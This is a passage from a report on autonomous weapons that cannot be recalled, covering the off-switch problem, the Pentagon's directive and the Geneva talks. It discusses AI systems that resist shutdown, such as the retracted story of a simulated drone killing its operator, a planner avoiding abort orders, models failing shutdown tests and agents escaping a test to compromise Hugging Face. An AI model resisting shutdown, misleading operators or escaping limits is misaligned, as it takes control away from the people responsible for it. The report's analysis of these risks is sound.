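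Heavy jamming would give software that plans its own actions an incentive to bypass periodic authorisation checks. An army that wanted both the software and the checks would have to put the checks where the software could not change them.

The model is very simple. It covers a single decision and assumes that deferring takes no time, although an operator with ten seconds to respond may not manage to look at the target. It also assumes that the human's choice is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, gather more information and then decide for itself. Making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make it more likely to defer, but also less useful.

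For a weapon, the most important assumption is that the machine serves the person who controls the off switch. The calculation counts civilians' lives only as much as that person values them. The pilots who hunted residents of Kherson would have allowed the attacks to go ahead, and a perfectly deferential drone would have carried them out.

An army's engineers can do the same calculation before they build a weapon. If they leave out the receiver for stop orders because they expect false ones, the engineers have made that choice, and the software has not learned to resist anything.

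### The claim that autonomous weapons may refuse recall

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies the argument to weapons. The white paper responds to the United Nations expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons, which Colijn and Podar think relies too much on testing and human oversight. In one scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a situation calms down, but the unit treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs" and continues operating. Colijn and Podar call this the "stop button problem".

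Their source for the problem is a theoretical paper on corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that accept correction. They do not report any test or incident in which a weapon resisted recall.

The weapons described in public also seem to lack the ability to predict the effects of being switched off, which the argument depends on. The Harpy matches radar signals, the SPICE-250 matches camera images, and the Zaporizhzhia drone, according to Ukrainian specialists, carried code for recognising objects such as propane tanks. Software like this can make serious mistakes, such as identifying a bus as a tank, but it can recognise a tank without predicting what happens if someone switches it off. No published description of these weapons mentions any representation of their own shutdown.

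Software can plan many moves ahead without resisting being shut down. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. It acts as if winning were its goal, but he is fairly confident that it has no information that people could shut it down. It also has no way to prevent them, so people alone decide whether it stops.

Armies keep most of their software secret, so public evidence cannot rule out a classified weapon that has learned to resist shutdown. But a weapon that does not respond to a recall is much more likely to have a broken link, a missing receiver, or a programmed rule to finish the mission. Anyone who expected drones to resist control would have seen resistance in the Reaper that flew on towards Tajikistan in 2009. To show learned resistance, investigators would need evidence that the weapon received a genuine order and that its software then acted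 to defeat the order in a way its designers had not intended. Colijn and Podar's scenario is more useful as a warning about future weapons than as a description of present ones.

### The simulated drone that killed its operator

In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described this happening in a simulation, but the claim was later denied. Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that was learning to destroy surface-to-air missiles. It earned points for destroying them, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*. He said that after trainers taught the drone not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

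Hamilton soon withdrew the story. In a notice the Society published on 2 June, he admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He also told the Society that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to an update to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. The Air Force said that people had taken his remarks out of context, according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*.

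The evidence for the test was his own talk, and he later retracted what he said. People understandably believed him at first, because his original words, "We were training it in simulation", sound like an account of a real test.

Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible. The part about the tower illustrates Thornley's concern about training, because the imaginary drone learns to avoid one way of silencing its operator and finds another. The rest of the story depends on whether the drone needed approval to attack, which Hamilton left unclear. In his account the operator would "say yes" to an attack, and the Society's summary, quoted by Willison (2023), gave the human the final decision. If the drone could not attack without approval, killing the operator would have ended its chances of earning points.

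Killing the operator would help only if the drone could attack without anyone's approval, as it can with an operator "on the loop". If every attack needed approval, the software might instead gain by misleading the operator, for example by reporting a doubtful target as a certain one.

### What would have to change

The risk would arise if an army gave control of weapons to planning software that predicted what its operators might do. The software would not need to be very intelligent. Suppose a mission planner compares two routes that are the same except that one stays in radio contact and the other runs behind hills. It predicts from earlier flights that operators will abort 10 percent of missions on the first route and none on the second, where their orders won't get through. If its score depends only on targets destroyed, it will choose the hills. The operators might see nothing odd about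 this, since hills also hide a drone from the enemy.

Designers could try to remove this incentive by giving an aborted mission the score that the planner expected it to earn. Thornley describes one such proposal, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, to add a correcting term that would keep an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Armstrong also co-wrote the corrigibility paper that Colijn and Podar cite, which describes several ways such agents can still fail to be safely stoppable. For example, an agent that is indifferent to its button has no incentive to keep the button working.

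Software that learns by trial and error might also learn to resist being shut down without making explicit predictions. If simulated operators interrupted it during training and each interruption lowered its score, it could learn to act in ways that made interruptions rarer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that some learning methods can avoid this distortion if the frequency of interruptions is limited.

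Language models come closer to meeting the argument's conditions, because they are trained on text that discusses shutdown and people increasingly use them as agents that can send messages and run programs. Some language models have failed to stop when told to in laboratory tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that none complied with every request. Thorstad cautions that such findings are weak evidence about situations with catastrophic stakes.

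A language model in command of drones could do much more than a model that only recognises targets. It might delay an abort order, give its commander a misleading reason to continue, or assign the target to another drone after someone had stopped the first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people stop dangerous systems, points out that when many agents work together, stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. It discusses an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It is worrying that the agents got round the limits on them, but this is not evidence that they would have resisted an order to shut down.

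An army could reduce the risk by keeping the controls that stop a weapon separate from the software that plans its mission. An abort order could go to a separate circuit that disarms the explosive charge, so that it would work whatever the planning software was doing. The order would not reach the circuit if the software had already flown the drone out of radio range, so the army would also have to limit where the drone could fly.

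## What law and military policy require

Engineers can build abort commands, timers and area limits into a weapon, but no treaty clearly requires an abort command. The law of war, which also applies to autonomous weapons, requires people to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. American policy adds limits on time and area, but an army could fully comply with it and still launch a weapon that nobody can recall. Governments have discussed new rules in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

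### The duty to cancel an attack

The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty part of customary law, which binds them too. The ICRC's wording of the customary rule requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

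The duty to cancel an attack depends on what a person knows and can do. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty falls only on people with the authority and practical ability to cancel the attack. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone who sees a child beside the target has both, and must steer away. Gunners cannot stop a shell that is already in the air, and many missiles cannot be stopped after launch either, but this does not make the weapons illegal.

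If an army removes the video link and the receiver from a drone, nobody will be in a position where Article 57(2)(b) requires them to stop it. Another part of the article partly closes this gap by requiring people who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. If a brigade has some drones it can recall and some it can't, and either kind would do the job, sending the second kind into a town would be hard to justify. The case against this is much weaker if enemy jamming would probably defeat the first kind, or if the brigade has only the second. The requirement applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, so it does not obviously cover a ministry that chose years earlier to buy only drones without receivers.

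The planner's judgement at launch has more time to become wrong when a weapon searches for a long time than when a shell is fired. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1 percent chance that civilians arrive at the place under attack. The chance that they arrive before impact is then about 1 percent for a shell that lands within a minute, almost 10 percent for a drone that searches for ten minutes, and 45 percent for one that searches for an hour. The planner can allow for this by choosing a small or empty area, or a short search. The drone's software may also check the target again before it dives, but that helps only with changes the software can recognise.

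The duty to cancel an attack also depends on when the attack begins, which no treaty settles. If it begins at launch, the duty applies throughout the search, and an army that has made cancelling impossible needs to justify that. If it begins only when the software selects a target, the attack may last a few seconds, with no person taking part. The first reading seems better, because legal duties fall on people and launching the weapon is the last thing a person does.

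### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or who can't defend themselves because they are wounded or sick, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. It protects anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so it still applies to a drone pilot who chooses not to look at the screen.

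Without a video link, it is much less clear what the attacker should have recognised. Gunners regularly shell trenches where somebody may be trying to surrender, and they usually break no law because they cannot know. An army could try to defend an autonomous drone attack in the same way. The comparison is weaker for a drone that targets people, because it picks out an individual at close range with a camera that may well record the raised hands, although no person sees the footage and the software may not be able to interpret it. It is unsettled whether the law judges what the attacker should have recognised by what the camera recorded or only by what people knew. An army can avoid much of the problem by using autonomous weapons only against objects such as radars.

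### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No international body checks these reviews, governments rarely publish them, and most states are not known to have a regular procedure for conducting them.

A drone that nobody can recall could pass a legal review, because a military could use it lawfully in some places, such as against warships far out at sea. A careful reviewer would approve it only for certain uses, such as short flights over areas without civilians. Protecting civilians would then depend on commanders keeping to those conditions.

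Software makes legal reviews harder because it is easy to change. Switching a drone's lost-link rule from "return to base" to "continue the attack" might take a few lines of code and leave the drone looking the same. Article 36 covers new weapons but does not specify how large a software change must be for the weapon to count as new.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The most detailed public rules on stopping autonomous weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It excludes mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably also excludes fibre-optic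 drones that a pilot steers all the way to impact.

| Subject | What the 2023 directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | The weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended | How long or how large these may be |
| A weapon that cannot keep to those limits | It ends the attack or gets more input from the operator | Which of the two it does |
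| Lost communications | No separate rule; they appear only as a possible cause of "failure" | Whether the weapon may go on attacking within its limits |
| Interference | "Appropriate" protection against tampering and cyberattack | Whether a stop order can get through jamming |
| Switching off | Clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate functions | Whether these work after launch |
| AI that behaves in unintended ways | The ability to disengage or deactivate it | What happens if the AI works as intended but the situation has changed |

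The time and area clause is the most useful of these for stopping a weapon. Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition 20 minutes to find a target in an area 3 km wide. When the time runs out, the munition must stop or ask its operator what to do. If its link is down, it can't ask and has to stop, so an enemy can't prevent the stop by jamming the link. But the clause does not forbid a munition that has lost its link from attacking during the 20 minutes.

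Scharre (2023), who compared the two editions for CNAS, points out that the 2012 edition limited only time and the 2023 edition added the limit on area. He also says the requirement for testing and training became softer. The Pentagon's tests and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

The 2023 edition also dropped the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous drone must not choose new targets after losing its link. A drone designed to do that still normally needs approval from senior officials, because it has an autonomous mode. However, engineers could check compliance with the old rule by cutting a drone's link and watching what it did, whereas compliance now depends on how officials classify the drone.

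The directive's definition of "failure" lists jamming and spoofing among the causes. It adds that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore accepts some unwanted attacks in return for successful missions. The choice between periodic authorisation and a rule to continue involves the same trade-off. The directive does not specify an acceptable ratio of unwanted attacks to successful missions.

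This definition also affects operator-supervised weapons, which must let their operators end an attack even "in the event of a weapon system failure". Since jamming can cause a failure, a weapon that keeps attacking when an enemy jams its link should not count as supervised, at least on a literal reading. Its developers could not then use the exemptions from senior review that the directive gives to some supervised weapons.

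Those exemptions cover only the defence of bases, ships and vehicles against objects. An autonomous weapon that attacks people needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The waiver clause does not mention the limits on time and area, so these should still apply, but the senior officials would not check them. Outsiders can't tell how often these reviews and waivers happen, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

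The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. One of them, "Governable", requires engineers to build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closest to a general duty to provide an off switch, but it applies only to unintended behavior. If a drone correctly finds and attacks a tank whose crew has just surrendered, its AI has arguably worked as its designers intended. The principle also covers only AI, so it might not apply to a weapon as simple as the Harpy.

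### Changes to American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The 2023 edition could have stayed in force for up to ten years, according to Human Rights Watch. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A new edition could change any of the clauses on stopping a weapon.

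Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a fast rewrite would cut testing and weaken commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) wrote that the existing rules ensure that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". The first description is right, but the second slightly overstates the rules. The 2023 edition requires a weapon to end an attack that it cannot complete within its limits. It does not clearly require that a person be able to end any attack at any time, except with supervised weapons.

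The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate these actions. Operators would move from being in the loop to being on the loop, so a broken communications link would no longer prevent new attacks. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

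A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, whose definition of autonomous weapons covers some missile defences, unless the official did not count those systems' older software as AI.

Rules about monitoring and deactivation also depend on people carrying them out. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. On three, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small,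 some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, someone has to be watching a system to deactivate it for unintended behavior. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

Congress may turn part of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for 2027 that would require human supervision of these weapons, methods for "intervention or termination", and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It would also require records of how each weapon selected its targets, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. The bill would create a much clearer duty to provide a way of stopping a weapon than anything in the 2023 directive, and the records would help investigators. But manual control needs a communications link,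 so the military would still have to decide what a drone should do when its link is jammed.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It also assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's draft does not bind anyone until Congress passes it. The text largely follows a bill from Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Senator Chris Coons. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The provisions could therefore return in a later bill if they are cut from this year's.

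### What other governments say

Ukraine's stated policy is that software may find a target, track it and steer the drone, but a person must make the final decision to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov's account of the tests in Crimea seems to contradict this. Both can be true if the policy makes an exception for tests, or if Ukraine counts the decision to launch as the final decision, in which case the policy would prohibit very little.

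In papers for the Geneva expert group, China listed five features of the unacceptable autonomous weapons it would ban: they are lethal, no human takes part at any point, nobody can stop them once they have started, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn and expand their own abilities in unexpected ways. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost nothing. A manufacturer could avoid it by fitting a receiver for a stop order, even if the enemy could easily jam it.

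Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. It has also told the expert group that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and partly or completely deactivate such a weapon. The Zaporizhzhia drone could not receive orders, so it would not have met that standard.

Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient, and has argued that autonomous functions can help armies comply with it. Britain has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It opposes systems that work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. That involvement can all come before launch, so a person who sets a target profile and a search area might satisfy the policy without being able to call the weapon back.

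In 2023 the United States launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, including Ukraine, Britain and Israel but not Russia or China. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the Pentagon's "Governable" principle, which it follows closely, this safeguard is weak when the software works properly but the situation has changed.

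### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC has proposed much stricter rules since 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, but they could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The rules would also limit how long and how widely these weapons operate, and require people to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

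These rules would have prohibited the quadcopters that a drone maker says killed soldiers near Bakhmut, because those drones could target people. The Zaporizhzhia drone was probably looking for propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people would not have covered it. It would still have broken the other rules, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, the city was full of civilians, and no operator could have deactivated the drone. A Harpy attacking a military radar in an empty desert would meet the limits on targets and situations, but it would still break the rules if its crew had no way to call it off.

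The last requirement, that a person be able to intervene "in time", would restrict armies the most. A drone designed to work through jamming may be out of contact when somebody needs to intervene. If "in time" means at any moment until impact, the rule would exclude most autonomous weapons where jamming is effective. If the rule only requires the weapon to carry a receiver and obey any order that arrives, many more designs could comply.

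### The expert group's drafts

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In its 2023 report, the group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target that autonomous weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their operation. It also recommended training for operators.

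An army can set all of these limits before launch. If the eventual instrument required only these limits, a drone with a timer, a geofence and no receiver could comply with it. The 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes took a similar approach. The ICRC's proposal differs because it also includes intervention after launch.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that in 2026 the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners thought this was enough to start negotiating a treaty. Four days before the convention's Seventh Review Conference opened, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

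### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November, after overnight negotiations. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for these weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 of the convention's 128 member states wanted a binding treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

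The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked a treaty. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings earlier in the week and left less time to settle the text.

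The dispute was partly over the wording of the mandate. Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one instead, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, whose report appears in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other accounts give the English word as "elaborate". Negotiating usually implies that states intend to reach a binding agreement, while they can elaborate a text and then decide that it is only guidance.

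The expert group now has until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol, Anews reported. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

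States that had agreed only to discuss these weapons have now agreed to produce a written text on them by a deadline. But the countries that opposed a binding treaty can still block one in 2028, and the law on recalling a weapon will stay the same for the next two years.

Supporters of a treaty are more numerous at the United Nations in New York. In October 2026, a month before the conference, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Some of the 163 states may not want a binding treaty, since a government can vote for negotiations without deciding what they should produce. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding.

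The committee votes by majority, however, so no single country can stop it. States frustrated with consensus negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be made the same way, but it would bind only the states that joined it. Russia, the United States and Israel have not joined any of the three earlier treaties.

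## The arguments for and against weapons that cannot be called back

Supporters of autonomous weapons want them to keep working after the enemy has cut the link to their operators, and some accept losing the power to recall them in return. Hardly anyone argues that an army ought to be unable to stop its own weapons. Much of the disagreement is about how often an army has to give up the power to recall its weapons to keep them working without the link.

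### Getting past the jammers

Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes guidance modules for small drones. He says that about 90 percent of drones miss their targets because of jamming or a lost link, according to UNIAN. His TFL-1 module steers the drone for the last 500 metres. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) reports the company's claim that the module makes missions two to five times as successful. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade uses the module, says it helps his pilots overcome jamming.

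The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* reports that the module adds about $70 to the price of a drone. Suppose a plain drone costs $400 and one in ten hits its target, so each hit costs $4,000. If the module doubles the success rate, a hit costs $2,350, and if it multiplies the rate by five, a hit costs $940. The module would pay for itself even if the seller had greatly exaggerated its benefit and it raised the success rate only from 10 to 12 percent.

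A weapon can still be useful even if the enemy can often switch it off. Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion for attack drones in 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on a national security site, and most of those drones had no AI guidance. The module is also fitted to drones that already have a radio for the pilot. Azhnyuk's figures therefore support building a drone that can finish an attack without its radio link, but they don't support leaving out the receiver. Supporters of leaving it out would have to show that the receiver itself reduces the number of successful attacks, and no public figures show this.

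Azhnyuk said in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that with any tool, "it's the human that decides how to use that tool". A human also decides how to use a drone that nobody can call back, but only once, and perhaps long before it explodes.

### Protecting the pilots

Drone pilots are now among the enemy's top targets. In an account of the damage done by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade said it lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation. While he was defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reports that after his dismissal in July 2026, he said that "robots and drones should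 fight wherever possible" to save soldiers' lives.

Moving the pilot further away would also save lives, and it would keep a person in control. According to the Ukrainian news site RegioNews, Fedorov himself told an interviewer in July 2025 that the immediate task was to let an operator fly a drone at the front from any city in the country, and that full autonomy might take years. Ukrainian ground robots reportedly held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while their operators stayed somewhere safe.

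Full autonomy doesn't remove everyone from the front line either, because somebody has to launch the drones. The quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account flew only 3 to 5 km, so their crew must have been well within reach of Russian drones. Autonomy would still have helped, since the crew could have left straight after launch and would have sent no radio signals for the enemy to trace.

An army can keep drone pilots far from the fighting and still be able to recall the weapon only if the long-distance link works well enough under jamming. A satellite or cable can carry the signal most of the way from a distant city, but the last stretch to the drone usually goes by radio, which a jammer beside the target can disrupt. Where that stretch fails, the army has to choose between exposing pilots to danger and giving up the ability to abort an attack.

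The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has more than 34,000 signatures, raised an older objection to sparing soldiers in this way. It accepted that machines would reduce the owner's casualties but warned of "lowering the threshold for going to battle". This is a serious worry when a government is considering an invasion, but it applies much less to Ukraine, which is defending itself against one.

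### Is human control already a fiction?

Some sceptics think that human oversight, the safeguard opponents of autonomy are defending, has mostly stopped working. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at Edinburgh who studies AI and war, called keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state platform UNITED24 Media. He thinks operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine and get little credit when they overrule it and turn out to be right.

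Figures from Ukraine give his argument some support. The country's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage for targets, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief. The software does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets, but exhausted analysts may approve whatever it finds.

This is a good argument against relying on a tired analyst's approval, but a poor one against an abort command. The analyst must find a reason to doubt one target in a long list, whereas a pilot who sees a soldier raise his hands already has a reason to stop. The crew that spared Ruslan Anitin near Bakhmut used that kind of control. Armies could test Hoskins's claim by checking their records for how often people overrule the software and how often they are right to do so.

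The Cipher Brief makes a stronger case for interceptor drones such as the Ukrainian Octopus, which is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, some drones could get through and kill people while the defenders waited for approval. The target has nobody on board, so a wrong decision usually does much less harm than it would in an attack on a vehicle.

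### Software compared with a shell

A shell explodes at or near the point where the gunners aimed it, regardless of who has arrived there since, whereas a drone's software can examine the target just before the drone strikes. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) supports strict international rules but still expects responsible governments to use these weapons for "increased precision" against military targets.

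Whether autonomous drones kill fewer bystanders than artillery depends on how often they pick the wrong target, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose artillery needs 40 shells to destroy a gun in a village, and each shell has a 1 percent chance of killing a bystander. The shells would kill 0.4 bystanders on average. Two autonomous drones could do the same job, but each has a 5 percent chance of picking the wrong vehicle and killing the two people in it, for an average of 0.2 deaths. If that chance were 15 percent, the average would rise to 0.6 deaths, and the shells would be safer.

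No army has published the error rate of such software in combat, where smoke, damage and decoys make recognition harder than in a test. Commanders might also attack more often if they believed their weapons were precise. In the example, even the better software would kill more people than the shells if it led the army to attack three times as often.

Comparing autonomous drones with shells also favours the drones by leaving out other alternatives. An army that can send an autonomous drone can often send a fibre-optic drone or one with terminal guidance instead, so that a person looks at the target as well. Precision does not protect civilians from a government that wants to kill them, and Help Net Security considers deliberate attacks on civilians the gravest danger of these weapons.

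Some people hope that software will eventually make moral judgements too. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks engineers could give attack drones a kind of moral configuration, according to Antena 3's *O problemă majoră de etică a războiului din Ucraina*, a Romanian summary of British press reports. Zee Talat, who works on language models at Edinburgh, replies that such models produce the most probable answer, which is not how people make moral decisions. Software might still provide useful restraint without making moral decisions, for example by not attacking whenever it detects raised hands. But an army would have to know how often the software recognises them.

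### Mistakes, surrender and ceasefires

The most direct argument against these weapons is that nobody can correct a mistake or change the weapon's instructions if the situation changes. The ICRC's underlying concern is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. If the weapon cannot be called back, that person cannot intervene even if they find out later.

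Supporters can fairly answer that armies have always used weapons they cannot recall. But the time between the last human decision and the impact has grown. Suppose an army is launching 300 weapons an hour when a ceasefire begins. If they are shells that fly for 40 seconds, about 3 are in the air. If they are drones that search for 20 minutes, there are 100, and if they can search for two hours, there are up to 600. Each could kill someone after the ceasefire has begun, and the other side might think the army broke it deliberately.

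Commanders who know about the ceasefire in advance can avoid most of this by launching nothing in the last 20 minutes or two hours before it starts. Surrender is a harder problem because a frightened soldier doesn't announce it in advance. Using these weapons only against objects would avoid much of the problem, but it would mean giving up the use Kokhanovskyy described.

The harm done by the lack of an abort command therefore depends on how often operators would want to stop an attack after launch, and how often they would have a working link at that moment. Armies with piloted drones could start to estimate this by counting the attacks their pilots break off. Without such a count, both sides argue mostly from examples.

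### Who is responsible

In August 2015, members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that because nobody would know which targets a weapon might select, "there would be no one to hold responsible" for the deaths. Human Rights Watch has similarly argued that it would be legally difficult and arguably unfair to punish a commander for a machine's unforeseeable actions.

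But the commander still chose to launch a weapon that could not be recalled. Anyone who sends one into a crowded town can foresee that civilians may die, even without knowing which ones. Courts can judge that decision much as they can judge a decision to shell the town. A gap in responsibility remains in a narrower set of cases, where the commander chose a sensible area and a short search but the software did something nobody expected. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so there may be no guilty person, although the state may still owe compensation.

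Keeping a human in control doesn't guarantee accountability. The pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson made every decision themselves, and their superiors let them continue. But a person who watches an attack and could stop it has a clear duty, and the video shows whether that person met it. If the weapon has no link to an operator, investigators may have only the launch order and whatever survives of the computer. The Cipher Brief proposes assigning responsibility when an army designs the system, rather than basing it on an operator's last click. This would work only if armies kept the records and showed them to someone independent.

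### Escalation and deterrence

The Scientific American essay also warned that autonomous weapons could start or escalate a conflict without a human decision. Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* supports this with a wargame run by the research organisation RAND, which found that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". A wargame can reveal ways a crisis might go wrong, but it can't show how likely they are. RAND's finding is also about speed rather than recall, and a slow weapon that nobody can recall might cause less trouble than a fast one with an abort command that nobody has time to use.

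Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* claims that an autonomous system "would have decided to fire" during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. That depends on the system's rules, since engineers could require a second sensor to confirm an attack. The article is more convincing about the need for time to think. It cites psychological research suggesting that people who do not take at least a minute to think tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. An abort command could give leaders that minute after launch if the weapon took longer than that to arrive.

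Fedorov takes the opposite view of stability. He has called autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and said they will protect the countries that have them, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg's account of a New York Times profile. Nuclear weapons deter partly because they are so destructive and so few countries have them. In October 2026 Fedorov conceded that autonomous weapons will be more accessible and harder to control, according to a translation by the news site Charter97. This weakens his comparison, because a weapon that many countries and groups own gives nobody a lasting advantage. To deter an enemy, small drones would also have to threaten losses it could not bear, and years of heavy losses to drones have not persuaded Russia to stop fighting.

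### The spread of the designs

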